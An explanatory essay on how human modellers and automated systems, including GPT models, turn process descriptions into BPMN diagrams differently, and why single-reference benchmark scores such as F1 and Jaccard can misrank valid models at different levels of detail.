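# Why human modellers and automated systems read the same text differently, and what this means for benchmark scores

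## From a written description to a model and a score

A process model is a diagram of how an organisation does a piece of work, showing the tasks, their order, and the decisions between them. Organisations draw these models to analyse the work, explain it to the people involved, or automate it. They often start from a text, called the process description, which is put together from interviews or workshops with people who know the job. The person or program that builds a model from this text is called the modeller.

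Modelling this way is slow. *Conversational Process Modeling* (Klievtsova, Benzin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that capturing how the work currently runs can take up to 60% of the time in a process management project. Researchers have been trying to automate modelling since about 2010, at first with hand-written grammar rules and now mostly with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text.

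To evaluate the software, researchers usually compare its model with one that a person made or approved, and score the match. But competent people draw different models from the same text. One modeller divides the work more finely than another, or adds a step that the text only implies. Rancea, Anghel and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layered AI Pipeline for BPMN Generation from Natural Language*, count such differences in interpretation among the reasons why organisations end up with inconsistent models. If a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring procedure) accepts only one model as the answer for a text, a good model based on another reading can score badly. The same problem arises when people label texts for research or grade the output of generative AI, but it is unusually clear in process models because anyone can count their parts.

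### The parts of a process model

Most of this research uses Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a drawing standard maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. The current version, *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014), is meant for diagrams that business people can read and developers can translate into working software.

A beginner needs four BPMN symbols, which *Business Process Model and Notation, v2.0* lists in its table of basic elements. A circle is an event, such as the start or end of the process. A rounded rectangle is a task. A diamond is a gateway, where the path splits or comes together again. An exclusive gateway sends each case down only one branch, while a parallel gateway opens all its branches at once. The arrows between these symbols are sequence flows, which show the order of the process.

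Under the standard's definition, a modeller uses a task where the work is "not broken down to a finer level" of detail. The definition sets no size for a task, so the modeller decides when to stop dividing. Both "handle complaint" and "open the envelope" can be tasks. A modeller who later wants more detail can replace a task with what BPMN calls a sub-process, a box that a reader can open to see a smaller diagram inside.

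Scoring treats the diagram as a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of links between them. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) represents each sequence flow as an ordered pair (x, y), meaning that an arrow runs from x to y. The graph doesn't record layout, so two diagrams that look nothing alike are the same model if they have the same nodes and the same pairs.

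### Getting from sentences to boxes

A modeller has to do more than pick out the verbs in a description. Bellan, Dragoni and Ghidini (2021), in *Process Extraction from Text*, point out that some sentences correspond to nothing in the model, that the order of the sentences can differ from the order of the work, and that a good task label can differ greatly from the wording of the text. The parts of a decision also tend to be scattered across the text. In a repair shop's description, for example, the technician might carry out another repair if a test finds an error, and otherwise the job is finished. The "if" and the "otherwise" belong to one gateway but may appear in different sentences, and the text will seldom mention where the branches rejoin.

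Rancea and colleagues' system, for example, first replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for, so that "He validates it" becomes "The manager validates the invoice". A language model trained for the purpose then labels words as activities, gateways or actors. A second model predicts the links between them, including links between elements several clauses apart, and a last stage checks the result against the rules of BPMN.

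A text can have more than one correct model. For example, when it describes something that happens repeatedly, a modeller can draw that as a sub-process or as one activity with a repetition marker, and both diagrams may be faithful to the text.

### Where the reference comes from

Fettke and Houy (2025), in *Evaluating the Process Modeling Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe the standard test set-up as a plain English text with one or more sample solutions in BPMN. The sample solution is the reference, also called the gold standard or the ground truth in the literature. Despite these names, somebody has to create the reference, and research teams do this in quite different ways.

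Brissard, Cuppens and Zouaq (2025), in *What is the Best Process Model Representation?*, built the PMo dataset of 55 descriptions, each paired with one model, from five older collections whose models domain experts had drawn or at least checked. One of those collections had several models for each text, graded from 0 to 5. For each text, the team took the models with the best grade and kept the one they judged closest to the description, preferring models that use only common symbols. Lauer and colleagues drew on the same collection, which by their count has 6 to 12 models per text, and also kept only models with the top grade. This is a sensible way to get a clean reference, but it removes the evidence in the source data of how much modellers differ.

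Another method is to mark up the text itself. For the PET dataset, described in *Process Extraction from Natural Language Text* (2022), Bellan, Ghidini and colleagues had three annotators label parts of each description following set rules, and then settled the disagreements between them.

A benchmark can also be built in reverse, from model to text. *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* (2026) starts from 750 existing BPMN models, of which 387 remained after translation and correction, and uses ChatGPT to write a description of each. It then tests whether a language model can rebuild the diagram from the description. The original diagram is easier to justify as the single correct answer here, since the text came from it. But a description that a chatbot writes from a diagram probably follows its boxes more closely than an account from someone who does the work,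 so the test may well be easier on the point where human readers diverge.

### Counting links

The most direct way to compare a model with a reference is to list the links in both and count how many they share. Klievtsova and colleagues do this by turning every arrow into a triple consisting of the symbol at one end, the connector, and the symbol at the other end. Comparing the triples gives three counts.

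- True positives (TP): links in both models.
- False positives (FP): links only in the model under test.
- False negatives (FN): links only in the reference.

Links that appear in neither model play no part. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

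Precision is the share of the tested model's links that are also in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's links that are also in the tested model. A modeller could raise precision alone by drawing only the safest links, or recall alone by drawing every possible link, so researchers often combine the two. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The Jaccard index is the number of links the two models share divided by the number of distinct links found in either model.

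F1 and Jaccard can be calculated from each other, since Jaccard = F1 / (2 − F1). They always rank two models in the same order, but Jaccard is lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An F1 of 0.67 is a Jaccard index of 0.50, so two studies can seem to disagree about how well a system does only because they report different measures. The Dice-Sørensen coefficient, which Brissard and colleagues use, is another name for F1. Two scores called F1 can also measure different things. *Beyond Control-Flow* (2026) reports an F1 computed from two process-mining quantities that concern the sequences of steps a model allows, so it is not comparable with an F1 over links.

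### Which tasks count as the same

Counting shared links requires a matching rule, which is a rule for deciding when two tasks are the same. If the reference has "check order" and the tested model has "verify the order", a computer that compares the labels letter by letter finds no match, and every link that touches the task is counted as wrong. Fettke and Houy call matching "far from easy", and the rules in use vary a lot.

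*BPMN Assistant* (2025) cleans up the labels and then requires them to be equal, with half a penalty where the label is right but the type of symbol is wrong. Brissard and colleagues use a looser rule. Their program turns each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases of similar meaning, and pairs two labels when their similarity exceeds 0.7. Each element can have only one partner, so if a coarse model uses one box to cover two boxes in the reference, at least one of those reference boxes goes unmatched.

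When a language model wrote "check and repair hardware" as one task, Klievtsova and colleagues accepted it as correct and split it in two by hand before counting. They also did not penalise a missing gateway where branches rejoin, because human modellers often leave it out.

### A worked example

Take a process description of one sentence: "The clerk receives the order, checks it and ships the goods." Suppose the reference has one task for each verb:

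start → receive order → check order → ship goods → end

That makes four links. Suppose three modellers submit their models, and the matching rule pairs two tasks only when they name the same action.

- Model A merges the first two tasks: start → process order → ship goods → end.
- Model B adds a task: start → receive order → check order → pack goods → ship goods → end.
- Model C leaves out the check: start → receive order → ship goods → end.

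The table lists the links of each model, with those that also occur in the reference in bold.

| Model | Links | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (merges) | start → process; process → ship; **ship → end** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| B (adds) | **start → receive**; **receive → check**; check → pack; pack → ship; **ship → end** | 3/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C (omits) | **start → receive**; receive → ship; **ship → end** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 2/5 |

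For Model A the count is one true positive, two false positives and three false negatives, hence a Jaccard index of 1/(1+2+3).

Model C has an obvious error. The text states that the clerk checks the order, but a new employee who followed Model C would ship the goods without checking it. Model A doesn't have this error because its first box covers both receiving and checking, and someone who only wants to know who hands what to whom might prefer it. Yet Model C scores higher than Model A on every measure, with a Jaccard index more than twice as high, and has the best precision of the three models.

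In a simple chain, each task has two links, so leaving out one task removes two reference links and adds one false link. Merging two neighbouring tasks under a new name removes three reference links and adds two false ones. Klievtsova and colleagues saw the effect of omissions in real models, where one skipped task or gateway caused several links to mismatch. The language models they tested had average Jaccard values of 0.51 to 0.71 for tasks alone and 0.21 to 0.39 for links.

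A four-link example exaggerates the gap. In a twelve-link chain, the same three changes give Jaccard values of 0.64 for merging, 0.79 for adding and 0.77 for omitting. But the order stays the same at any length, so a bigger test set would not put Model A ahead of Model C.

A different matching rule might change Model A's score. If the scorer accepts "process order" as a match for "receive order", Model A has exactly the same links as Model C, and the sound model and the faulty one tie at 2/5. If the modeller had written "receive and check order" instead, and the scorer split merged tasks by hand as Klievtsova and colleagues did, Model A would match the reference exactly and score 1. The diagram's shape and the reference are the same in each case.

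Model B raises a different doubt because its modeller inferred a step, "pack goods", that the sentence does not mention. Most people would agree that goods need packing before they ship, but the addition still gives Model B two false positives and reduces its recall by a quarter.

How to interpret such numbers depends on what the reference is supposed to be. Lauer and colleagues want to measure semantic quality, meaning that a model contains every true statement about the process and no false ones. Checking this against the real process is impractical, so they assume that the reference meets both conditions and treat closeness to it as quality. On that assumption, Model A is a poor model. They concede that their label matching may penalise valid alternative wordings and differences in the level of detail. *tok* (2026), which introduces a text notation for BPMN and tests language models on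 the PMo dataset, makes a more modest claim for its score, which, with one model per description, "measures agreement with one reading of each text". Fettke and Houy regard it as more or less unknown whether measures of this kind capture modelling ability at all. Model A's score of 1/6 could therefore mean that it is a bad model, or only that it is far from the one reading that somebody chose as the reference.

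## A test in which human models scored below a program

Model A was an invented example, but Klievtsova and colleagues found the same problem in real diagrams. In an extended version of their study, dated January 2024, they scored seven human-made process models and seven from a 2010 rule-based program against the same reference. The human models scored lower on precision, recall and the Jaccard index, yet the team judged all seven of them correct and only four of the program's. They concluded that such metrics "cannot be considered objective and universal".

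The conclusion is probably right, but the human scores are weak evidence for it. Two of them contradict each other, and the team assumed without checking that the human models were correct. The language models' results in the same tables are stronger evidence.

### How the annotators made the reference

The reference comes from PET, the dataset of annotated process descriptions. Bellan and colleagues started from 47 texts in an older collection, which Friedrich had used to test the 2010 program. Five BPMN experts annotated the texts, with three working on each one.

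The annotators marked stretches of words and tagged each one, rather than drawing diagrams. In "The office sends the forms to the customer by email", the activity is only the word "sends". The forms are its "activity data", the office and the customer are actors, and "by email" is a "further specification", the tag for important details that fit nowhere else. Annotators also linked the marked words to each other, for example with a flow relation from one activity to the next. Where the branches of a decision rejoined, they linked the end of each branch to whatever came next.

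Before measuring agreement, the team ran a script to fix markings that broke the guidelines. For instance, it removed modal verbs from activities and added missing articles to actors. The team then compared the annotators in pairs and calculated an F1 score for each pair. Two markings agreed only if they covered exactly the same words and had the same tag. For a relation, the words at both ends also had to match. The table gives the average scores.

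| Element or relation | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|
| Activity | 0.912 |
| Actor | 0.893 |
| Exclusive gateway | 0.870 |
| Activity data | 0.822 |
| Condition | 0.806 |
| Parallel gateway | 0.800 |
| Further specification | 0.373 |
| **All elements** | **0.846** |
| Sequence flow | 0.803 |
| **All relations** | **0.809** |

The script probably raised these figures, because it removed disagreements such as one annotator marking "must check" and another marking "check", which exact matching counts as different. But exact matching can also understate agreement, because two people can agree completely about what happens and still differ over where a phrase ends.

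Annotators agreed poorly on the "further specification" tag, which requires them to decide which details are important enough to mark. This barely affects the overall agreement figure because only 64 of the 1,660 elements in the finished dataset have that tag.

The sequence flow figure, 0.803, is the most relevant to a score that counts arrows. It corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.67, which means that two BPMN experts following the same guidelines differed on about a third of the flow links that either had marked, even after a script had tidied their annotations.

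While settling the remaining differences, the team dropped two of the 47 texts because the annotators couldn't work out which process elements some passages contained. Bellan, van der Aa and colleagues (2022) explain in *PET*, a shorter paper on the dataset, that those passages allowed more than one interpretation. The dataset therefore lacks the two texts that would have been most useful for studying how readings differ.

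### Seven short texts

Klievtsova and colleagues picked seven of the remaining 45 texts and drew a reference BPMN model for each by hand, following the PET annotations.

The researchers wanted texts of varying length and complexity, and the seven they used range from 29 to 162 words and from 3 to 11 tasks. But the average PET text has 168 words, so even the longest of the seven is slightly shorter than average, and the test's results come only from short texts.

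The reference also cannot contain inferred steps, because the annotators could only mark words that were in the text. Since an activity is usually a single verb, the reference tends to have one task per action word. A modeller who adds a step or combines two verbs into one task therefore departs from the reference, even if the result is sensible, while someone who goes through the text verb by verb starts out close to it.

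### The program and the human models

Friedrich's program goes through the text in roughly that way. In their review of such systems, Bellan and colleagues describe it as a chain of rules built around existing language tools. It parses each sentence into a tree, determines whether the verb is active or passive, and extracts the actor and the action. It then uses the whole text to identify what words like "it" refer to, and finds the gateways by checking for conditional words on a fixed list. WordNet and VerbNet, two large databases of words and their relations, help it handle variations in writing style. A final set of rules turns the results into a BPMN diagram.

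Friedrich compared the program's diagrams with those that came with the 47 texts and found an average similarity of 77%. The measure was based on graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one diagram into another, so the score doesn't mean that 77% of the diagrams were right.

The human models in the new test are diagrams from that same collection. This is clearest in the conference version of the study, *How Can Generative AI Empower Domain Experts in Creating Process Models?* by Klievtsova, Mangler and colleagues, which takes both the human models and the program's output from Friedrich's thesis. It also warns that the human models are not a gold standard, because many of them had been translated from other modelling languages without expert validation.

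The warning comes from the people who built PET. They had considered the old diagrams unreliable as a reference for this reason, so they annotated the texts from scratch. Friedrich had used these diagrams as the reference when testing the program. The new study tested the diagrams themselves, with the PET annotations as the reference.

### The scores

The table shows the average scores over the seven texts. The last column is the GPT-4 setting with the highest Jaccard index.

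| | Human models | 2010 program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Jaccard | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Counted as correct | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The language-model results are now out of date. The team tested the 2023 versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, while Lauer and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers 17 open-source models. BPMN's own file format was too long for the models of the time, so the team had them write their diagrams in a compact text notation, either Mermaid or Graphviz.

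In that part of the study, GPT-4's Jaccard index was 0.13 with Graphviz and 0.14 with Mermaid when it received only the process description. When the prompt also explained how to write the diagram down, the scores rose to 0.50 and 0.54. The texts and the language model were the same, so most of the original shortfall had little to do with how well GPT-4 read.

Klievtsova and colleagues have a different explanation for the human models' low precision. They suggest that people tend to choose another level of abstraction when they model, and to add tasks that they infer from the text. The conference version illustrates this with a short text about buying shoes and several models of it. It marks three of the models as correct, but none of them has a Jaccard index above 0.43.

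### Two scores that cannot both be right

The explanation sounds plausible, but the human precision of 0.38 is hard to accept because the human models have a Jaccard index of 0.47. A Jaccard index can't be higher than precision on the same links, since links missing from the tested model lower the index but not precision. This is true for each text, so it is also true for the averages over all seven.

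If all the links are pooled, the three measures are tied together by a formula:

$$\frac{1}{\text{Jaccard}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

A precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.58 give a Jaccard index of about 0.30. An index of 0.47 with the same recall would require a precision of about 0.71. The conference version repeats the figures 0.38, 0.58 and 0.47, with no explanation of the conflict.

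The Jaccard index is below both precision and recall for all 24 combinations of language model, notation and prompt that the study reports, and for the 2010 program. Only the human column breaks the rule, which looks more like a slip in that column than an unusual way of calculating.

The team's explanation fits only if the precision of 0.38 is right and another figure is wrong. Recall divided by precision gives the size of the tested models relative to the reference. If 0.38 is right, the human models had about 1.5 times as many links as the reference, as you would expect from people who add steps. If the true precision is around 0.71, they had only about 0.8 times as many, so people would have merged or left out steps, and their precision would be higher than the program's.

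The ranking is less in doubt than the figures, because if only one of the two figures is wrong, the human models still score below the program on the other and on recall. The team has put its evaluation spreadsheets in a public repository, *convermod*, so a recount should be able to settle the matter.

### Were the human models correct?

The other half of the finding is that the human models were all correct. The team assumed this, as the extended version acknowledges. An expert judged each of the other models true or false by comparing the diagram with the text. A model passed if it captured all the logical aspects of the description. Missing, substituted or added elements were acceptable as long as they didn't contradict the text. This standard is sensible, and Model A from the worked example would probably meet it.

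The conference version lists the same seven out of seven but omits the sentence about the assumption, which is odd because it also warns readers about unvalidated translations. Some of the seven diagrams may well be faulty, and those faults could explain part of the gap.

A mistake can also lower the score exactly as much as a thoughtful addition does. If someone translating a diagram into BPMN leaves a stray symbol between two tasks, the score drops by the same amount as it did in Model B for "pack goods", a step that any experienced clerk would expect to see.

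There are more innocent ways for the diagrams to drift from the reference, too:

- The collection pairs texts with diagrams from industry and textbooks, so whoever drew a diagram may have known things about the process that the text leaves out.
- Some of the English texts were machine translations, and PET's annotators corrected errors in them. The old diagrams and the new reference may not rest on quite the same wording.
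- The scoring rules may have favoured the language models. Both papers describe the team's leniency over merged tasks and missing gateways for the language models' output, and neither mentions it for the human diagrams.

It is not known how much each of these contributed, but PET's agreement figures show that a perfect score was never realistic. Even with shared guidelines, the annotators reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.67 when their flow links were compared with each other. The comparison with the human models is rough because PET's figure measures agreement on exact stretches of words, not boxes in a diagram. Still, the human models' score of 0.47 looks less alarming when compared with 0.67 instead of 1.

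### Better evidence in the same tables

Scores still diverge from correctness when the human models are excluded. This comparison is fairer because an expert judged every model in it. The table lists every set of seven models with a Jaccard index of at least 0.50.

| Modeller and notation | What the prompt added to the description | Jaccard | Correct, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mermaid | notation rules, task list, BPMN summary | 0.59 | 5 |
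| 2010 program | (no prompt) | 0.58 | 4 |
| GPT-4, Mermaid | notation rules, task list | 0.57 | 6 |
| GPT-4, Graphviz | notation rules, task list | 0.56 | 4 |
| GPT-4, Mermaid | notation rules | 0.54 | 6 |
| GPT-3, Mermaid | notation rules | 0.52 | 3 |
| GPT-4, Graphviz | notation rules | 0.50 | 6 |

The set with the lowest Jaccard index has as many correct models as any other, and the set scoring slightly above it has half as many. Someone choosing between these systems by their Jaccard index would therefore learn almost nothing about which of them gets the process right.

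The index is still somewhat useful. The study reports the Jaccard score and the number of correct models for twelve GPT settings. The scores range from 0.15 to 0.59, and over that whole range their correlation with the number of correct models is about 0.6. A very low score is a bad sign, but score differences among the better systems carry little information, and those are usually the systems people want a benchmark to compare.

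With only seven texts, a gap of one or two correct models could easily be due to chance. The verdicts also depend on judgement, and Klievtsova and colleagues concede in the conference version that an expert's background and experience affect them. The table is therefore good evidence that similar scores can hide different levels of correctness, but it doesn't reliably show which setting was best.

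The wording of the texts also mattered. No GPT model got the longest text right, and half of the attempts at a text with only 39 words and three tasks also failed. The team put the failures on the short text down to repetition, ambiguity and unnatural sentences. After they rewrote both texts more clearly, GPT-4 got two of four attempts right for the long text and all four for the short one.

### What people chose in the survey

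The team also asked 40 students and professionals which model best matched a given description. The survey used five of the seven texts. It left out the two shortest, for which every correct GPT model was identical to the reference, so there was nothing to choose between. It seems that different readers can produce the same model when a text has only 30 words and four tasks.

Each question offered the reference model and one to four GPT models that had passed the correctness check. Participants could also suggest their own model. They chose the reference in 19% of answers and a GPT model in 69%.

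The team takes this as a preference for the GPT models and backs it with a significance test. But the test compares the answers with a hypothesis the team made up, that 80% of people would choose the reference. The test clearly rejects that hypothesis, as it would have if everyone had answered at random.

A fairer comparison is with random choice. In a question with five options, four are GPT models, so random choice would pick a GPT model 80% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two options. The exact mix of questions isn't stated, but if the five questions ranged from two options to five, random choice would pick the reference between 26% and 44% of the time. Among the actual answers that picked one of the models on offer, about 22% picked the reference.

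People chose the reference no more often than chance would predict, and perhaps a little less. If it were plainly the best reading of each text, they should have chosen it more often. The more experienced modellers were more inclined to propose something of their own than to choose the reference. Showing a real preference for GPT models would take stronger evidence, and the team advises caution because the sample was small.

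### A second set of texts

Klievtsova and colleagues had tuned their prompts on PET by trial and error. They also couldn't rule out that the GPT models had seen the dataset in training. As a control, they ran GPT-4 with Mermaid and two of the better prompts on a separate collection of 21 process descriptions.

One prompt gave 10 correct models and the other 8, so 18 of the 42 models (43%) were correct. On the seven PET texts, the same two prompts had given 12 correct models out of 14. For nearly half of the new texts, one prompt's model was correct and the other's was not. Some of the failed models clearly broke BPMN rules, for example by placing an end event in the middle of the process. In others, GPT-4 had turned an example mentioned in the text into a separate task.

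More than half of these models were wrong, although their content was on average 74% similar to the text by the team's measure. The measure compares the meaning of the words, so a diagram that uses all the right words can score well even if its arrows are in the wrong places.

The study also used the same collection to compare how many tasks people and language models find. Modelling novices had drawn 8 to 11 models for each text, with an average of about 12 tasks per model in the results tables but 14 in the description of the collection. When asked to list the main tasks in each text, five GPT models gave 7 to 10 on average. When the prompt limited each label to three to five words, GPT-4's average rose from 9.7 tasks to 11.6, close to the human number. The other GPT models' averages changed much less.

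The team thinks the gap arises because people add tasks and split them more finely, while GPT models stay with the wording of the text. That may be so, but the prompt asked for the "main" tasks, which encourages a shorter list. The count also changes easily. An instruction about label length, which didn't mention the number of tasks, raised it to 11.6 and closed most of the gap.

Models with similar numbers of tasks can still contain different tasks. The team compared each GPT list with the human models for the same text, treating two tasks as the same if their wording was similar enough. Before the limit on labels, about 4.9 of GPT-4's tasks had a counterpart in the average human model and 4.8 had none. After the limit, 5.6 had a counterpart and 6.0 had none, so most of the tasks GPT-4 had added were ones that people hadn't drawn or had named differently.

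Those 5.6 GPT-4 tasks matched 7.8 tasks in the human models. Two or more human tasks therefore often matched the same GPT-4 task, as one would expect if the novices had divided some of the work more finely than GPT-4 did.

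## Level of detail: how finely readers divide the same events

Two models can describe the same work at different levels of detail, or granularity, which is how finely a reader divides events into separate steps. For example, a novice may use two tasks for what GPT-4 represents as one. Counting tasks isn't enough to establish such a difference, because a model can also have fewer tasks when its author skipped something.

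*Business Process Model Abstraction* (Smirnov, 2011) gives three models of a single text about an office that produces forecasts. A clerk receives a request by email, asks for data, records the request, and archives the data when it arrives. Then either an analyst does a quick analysis or a senior analyst does a full one with a simulation. Finally, the clerk generates a report and sends it to the customer. The most detailed model has 13 activities, the next has five, and the coarsest has only "receive forecast request", "perform data analysis" and "issue report". Someone who worked in that office would recognise the process in all three models. Smirnov drew them as an illustration, so they do not show how often modellers diverge.

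### Merging, generalising and leaving out

The sentence "The librarian checks the returned book for damage, scans its barcode and puts it back on the shelf" produces three tasks if each verb becomes a task. A modeller who wants less detail can do any of the following.

- **Merge steps into a larger one.** "Check for damage" and "scan barcode" become "check in book", followed by "shelve book".
- **Replace a step by a more general kind.** "Scan barcode" becomes "record return". There are still three tasks in the same order.
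- **Leave a step out.** The model goes straight from "check for damage" to "shelve book".

Merging and generalising are easy to confuse because both produce a vaguer label. Tversky and Hemenway (1984) distinguish partonomies, which organise things by their parts (a hand is part of an arm), from taxonomies, which organise them by kind (a robin is a kind of bird). Scanning the barcode is part of checking in a book, but it is a kind of recording.

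A single label can both merge steps and generalise beyond them. Model A's "process order" merges receiving and checking the order, but the phrase is general enough to cover cancelling it too. "Receive and check order" merges the same two steps without generalising.

All three operations lose information. After the merge, a reader can't tell that the librarian looks for damage before scanning. After the generalisation, a reader can still tell the order of the steps, but not whether the librarian uses a scanner or a paper ledger. Leaving the step out is more drastic because the diagram gives no sign that anything is missing.

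Smirnov's framework covers merging steps (aggregation), which makes the model coarser, and leaving them out (elimination), which reduces how much of the process the model covers. Aggregation can preserve totals. If checking costs €2 and scanning costs €1, the merged task costs €3, whereas a model that leaves out the scan gives the wrong cost for the whole process. Generalising a single label falls outside the framework, because an abstraction must reduce the number of elements. It still matters for benchmarks, since a general label may fail to match the reference even when every box is in the right place.

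Merging activities also carries risks. Smirnov's three-activity model hides the choice between a quick and a full analysis inside "perform data analysis". The five-activity model misrepresents the order of events, which is harder to notice. It merges receiving and recording the request into "receive forecast request", and all the steps for obtaining the data into "handle data", with an arrow from the first to the second. But the clerk asks for the data before recording the request, so part of "handle data" happens before "receive forecast request" is finished. Smirnov calls a merge that avoids this problem order-preserving.

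### How people divide an activity they watch

Like readers of process descriptions, people watching someone act have to decide where one step ends. In the early 1970s the psychologist Darren Newtson developed a way to study this decision, in which viewers press a button whenever they think one unit of activity ends and another begins.

Zacks and Tversky (1997), in *What's Happening?*, used a version of this method with 32 students. The students watched films of someone making a bed, doing the dishes, assembling a saxophone and fertilising houseplants, each acted from a twelve-step script. Half first marked the smallest units that seemed "natural and meaningful" to them, and the other half marked the largest. After a short delay, they all repeated the task with the opposite instruction.

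On average, the boundary of a large unit was about 2.5 seconds from the nearest boundary of a small one, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. Zacks and Tversky conclude that people perceive events as a hierarchy, with small events nested inside larger ones.

The result from their other measure is less clear-cut. When they cut the films into one-second intervals, a student's coarse and fine boundaries fell in the same interval 2.50 times per film, against 1.92 expected by chance. That difference is statistically solid but not large, so the nesting seems real but rather loose.

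The same students found both large and small units that they could accept as natural, so an instruction to divide an activity "naturally" doesn't determine the level of detail. The experiment can't show which level they would have chosen on their own, because its instructions specified the level.

The students divided familiar activities about as finely as unfamiliar ones, pressing the key about as often for both. Familiarity did make the nesting tighter on the measure of distance, and nearly did on the other measure. This is only a weak hint about experienced modellers, because knowing how to make a bed is very different from the expertise of someone who has run a claims department for ten years.

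### Means and aims

People can also divide an act the same way and still disagree about what it is. Someone who flips a switch is moving a finger, turning on a light and perhaps getting ready to read. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory concerns which of these descriptions people adopt. Low-level descriptions cover how someone does the act, and high-level ones cover why.

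In one of two experiments on the theory reported in *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984), people drank coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, awkward one, then rated how well different descriptions fitted what they had done. Those with the awkward cup gave relatively more weight to the mechanics, such as lifting a cup to their lips, while those with the ordinary cup leaned more towards descriptions such as getting energised. According to the theory, people attend to the details of an action when it is difficult.

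Modellers may draw more boxes for the parts of a text they find hard. This prediction needs its own test, because drinking from a heavy cup is too different from reading to be good evidence for it.

In process models, two labels for the same sentence can differ in when the task counts as done, as well as in level of detail. For example, one modeller writes "send form to manager" and another writes "obtain approval". If the manager refuses, the clerk has finished the first task but not the second, so the second label isn't simply a coarser version of the first. The labels also share no words, which makes them hard for a matching rule to pair.

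### What the diagram is for

Modellers choose a level of detail for more practical reasons than people watching a film do. Smirnov worked with AOK, a German health insurer that had over 4,000 process models. Its model of how staff handle registration forms has more than 300 nodes, of which about 150 are activities. The human resources department needs that much detail because it estimates staff time from the average duration of each activity and the probability of each path. Managers who want to understand the process quickly can't use a diagram of that size, and modelling guidelines recommend about 50 elements. AOK therefore needs two models of the same process, since neither would meet both needs.

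Smirnov interviewed AOK employees and searched the literature to find situations where people want a less detailed model. Eighteen people from the IT company Infosys and the software vendor Pallas Athena then judged the resulting 14 use cases. A yes counted as 1, a no as −1 and "undecided" as 0, so each use case could score at most 18.

| What the user wants to see | Total score |
|---|---|
| Coarse steps in their order | 16 |
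| Only the most frequent routes through the process | 16 |
| Only frequent activities | 13 |
| Only expensive activities | 0 |
| Coarse steps without their order | −2 |

The two favourite use cases call for different operations. A modeller merges activities to produce the coarse overview, but has to leave things out to show only the frequent routes, so an omission can be exactly what the user asked for. But several participants objected that dropping minor activities often loses too much information, and suggested merging them instead. Smirnov added this merging as a new use case.

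These are preferences stated by a small group of professionals, who did not have to draw anything. But the option that left out the order of the steps scored worst, and Smirnov dropped it from the catalogue, which suggests that people who want less detail still care about the order.

BPMN does little to limit the level of detail, since sub-processes can contain further sub-processes for as long as there is something to describe. An organisation can set its own rules. One participant in Smirnov's study saw no use for automatic abstraction because people at their workplace already modelled every process at five fixed levels. Without such rules, the level of detail may vary even within a single diagram. In *The Triconnected Abstraction of Process Models*, Polyvyanyy, Smirnov and Weske describe modelling as a creative task whose results can mix small, short-lived tasks with general activities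 that span several departments.

If a benchmark doesn't specify who the diagram is for or how it will be used, modellers have to imagine this themselves. Two people who would have drawn the same diagram for AOK's managers may then draw different ones just because one of them imagined the human resources department as the reader.

### Does the text settle it?

One could object that the modeller's job is to represent the text, which already has a level of detail, so if the author wrote three verbs, the model should have three tasks. This rule would at least make the reference model less arbitrary.

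Suppose that registering a customer in an office means checking their identity, entering their address and assigning a customer number. The rule gives one task for "The clerk registers the new customer" but three for "The clerk checks the customer's identity, enters the address and assigns a number", although both sentences describe the same work. The number of tasks in the model therefore depends on the writer's choice of wording, and the writer may have had no diagram in mind.

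But the objection is partly right. A modeller can't learn about a customer number from the word "registers", so drawing the finer model means adding steps inferred from other knowledge. The text limits how fine a model can be if the modeller uses only what it states, but it doesn't similarly limit how coarse the model can be, since anyone who has read the three-verb version can sum it up as "register customer".

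Counting verbs also requires interpretation. In their review of extraction systems, Bellan and colleagues describe one by van der Aa and colleagues that has to classify each verb as an action, an occurrence or a state. It also looks for activities in nouns, as in "the creation of a claim". A rule of one task per verb would miss that activity and would count "the form is on the desk" as a task.

Smirnov's forecast text contains a harder case. It describes a "quick" analysis "that includes a data preparatory step and the quick analysis itself", using the same name for the whole and one of its two parts. The 13-activity model has two tasks here and the five-activity model has one. Both follow the wording closely, so the text gives no basis for choosing between them.

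A rule such as one task per verb helps different annotators produce the same reference, which is useful if the aim is to test whether software can follow the rule. But a modeller who doesn't know the rule, or whose readers need a different level of detail, can break it without misunderstanding the text.

### One box against several

When two models of the same process differ in detail, one box in the coarse model often corresponds to several boxes in the fine one, which is a one-to-many match. Kuss (2019), in *Evaluation of process model matching techniques*, notes that the literature mostly equates the difficulty of matching two models with such differences in detail.

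A small piece of the forecast process shows what they do to a score. Treat the quick analysis and the report as a process of their own, and use the detailed version as the reference:

start → prepare data for quick analysis → perform quick data analysis → generate forecast report → send report → end

The model under test has the coarser labels:

start → perform quick analysis → issue report → end

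The reference has five links and the tested model has three. Suppose each box can have only one partner, as in Brissard and colleagues' matching rule. Based on their wording, "perform quick analysis" would probably pair with "perform quick data analysis", and "issue report" with "send report". Only the last link, from the report to the end, is then the same in both models. The first row of the table gives the resulting scores, and the other two rows show how they change if the scorer accepts one-to-many matches.

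| How the scorer treats the coarse boxes | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner each | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| Several partners each, links inside a box count as missing | 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
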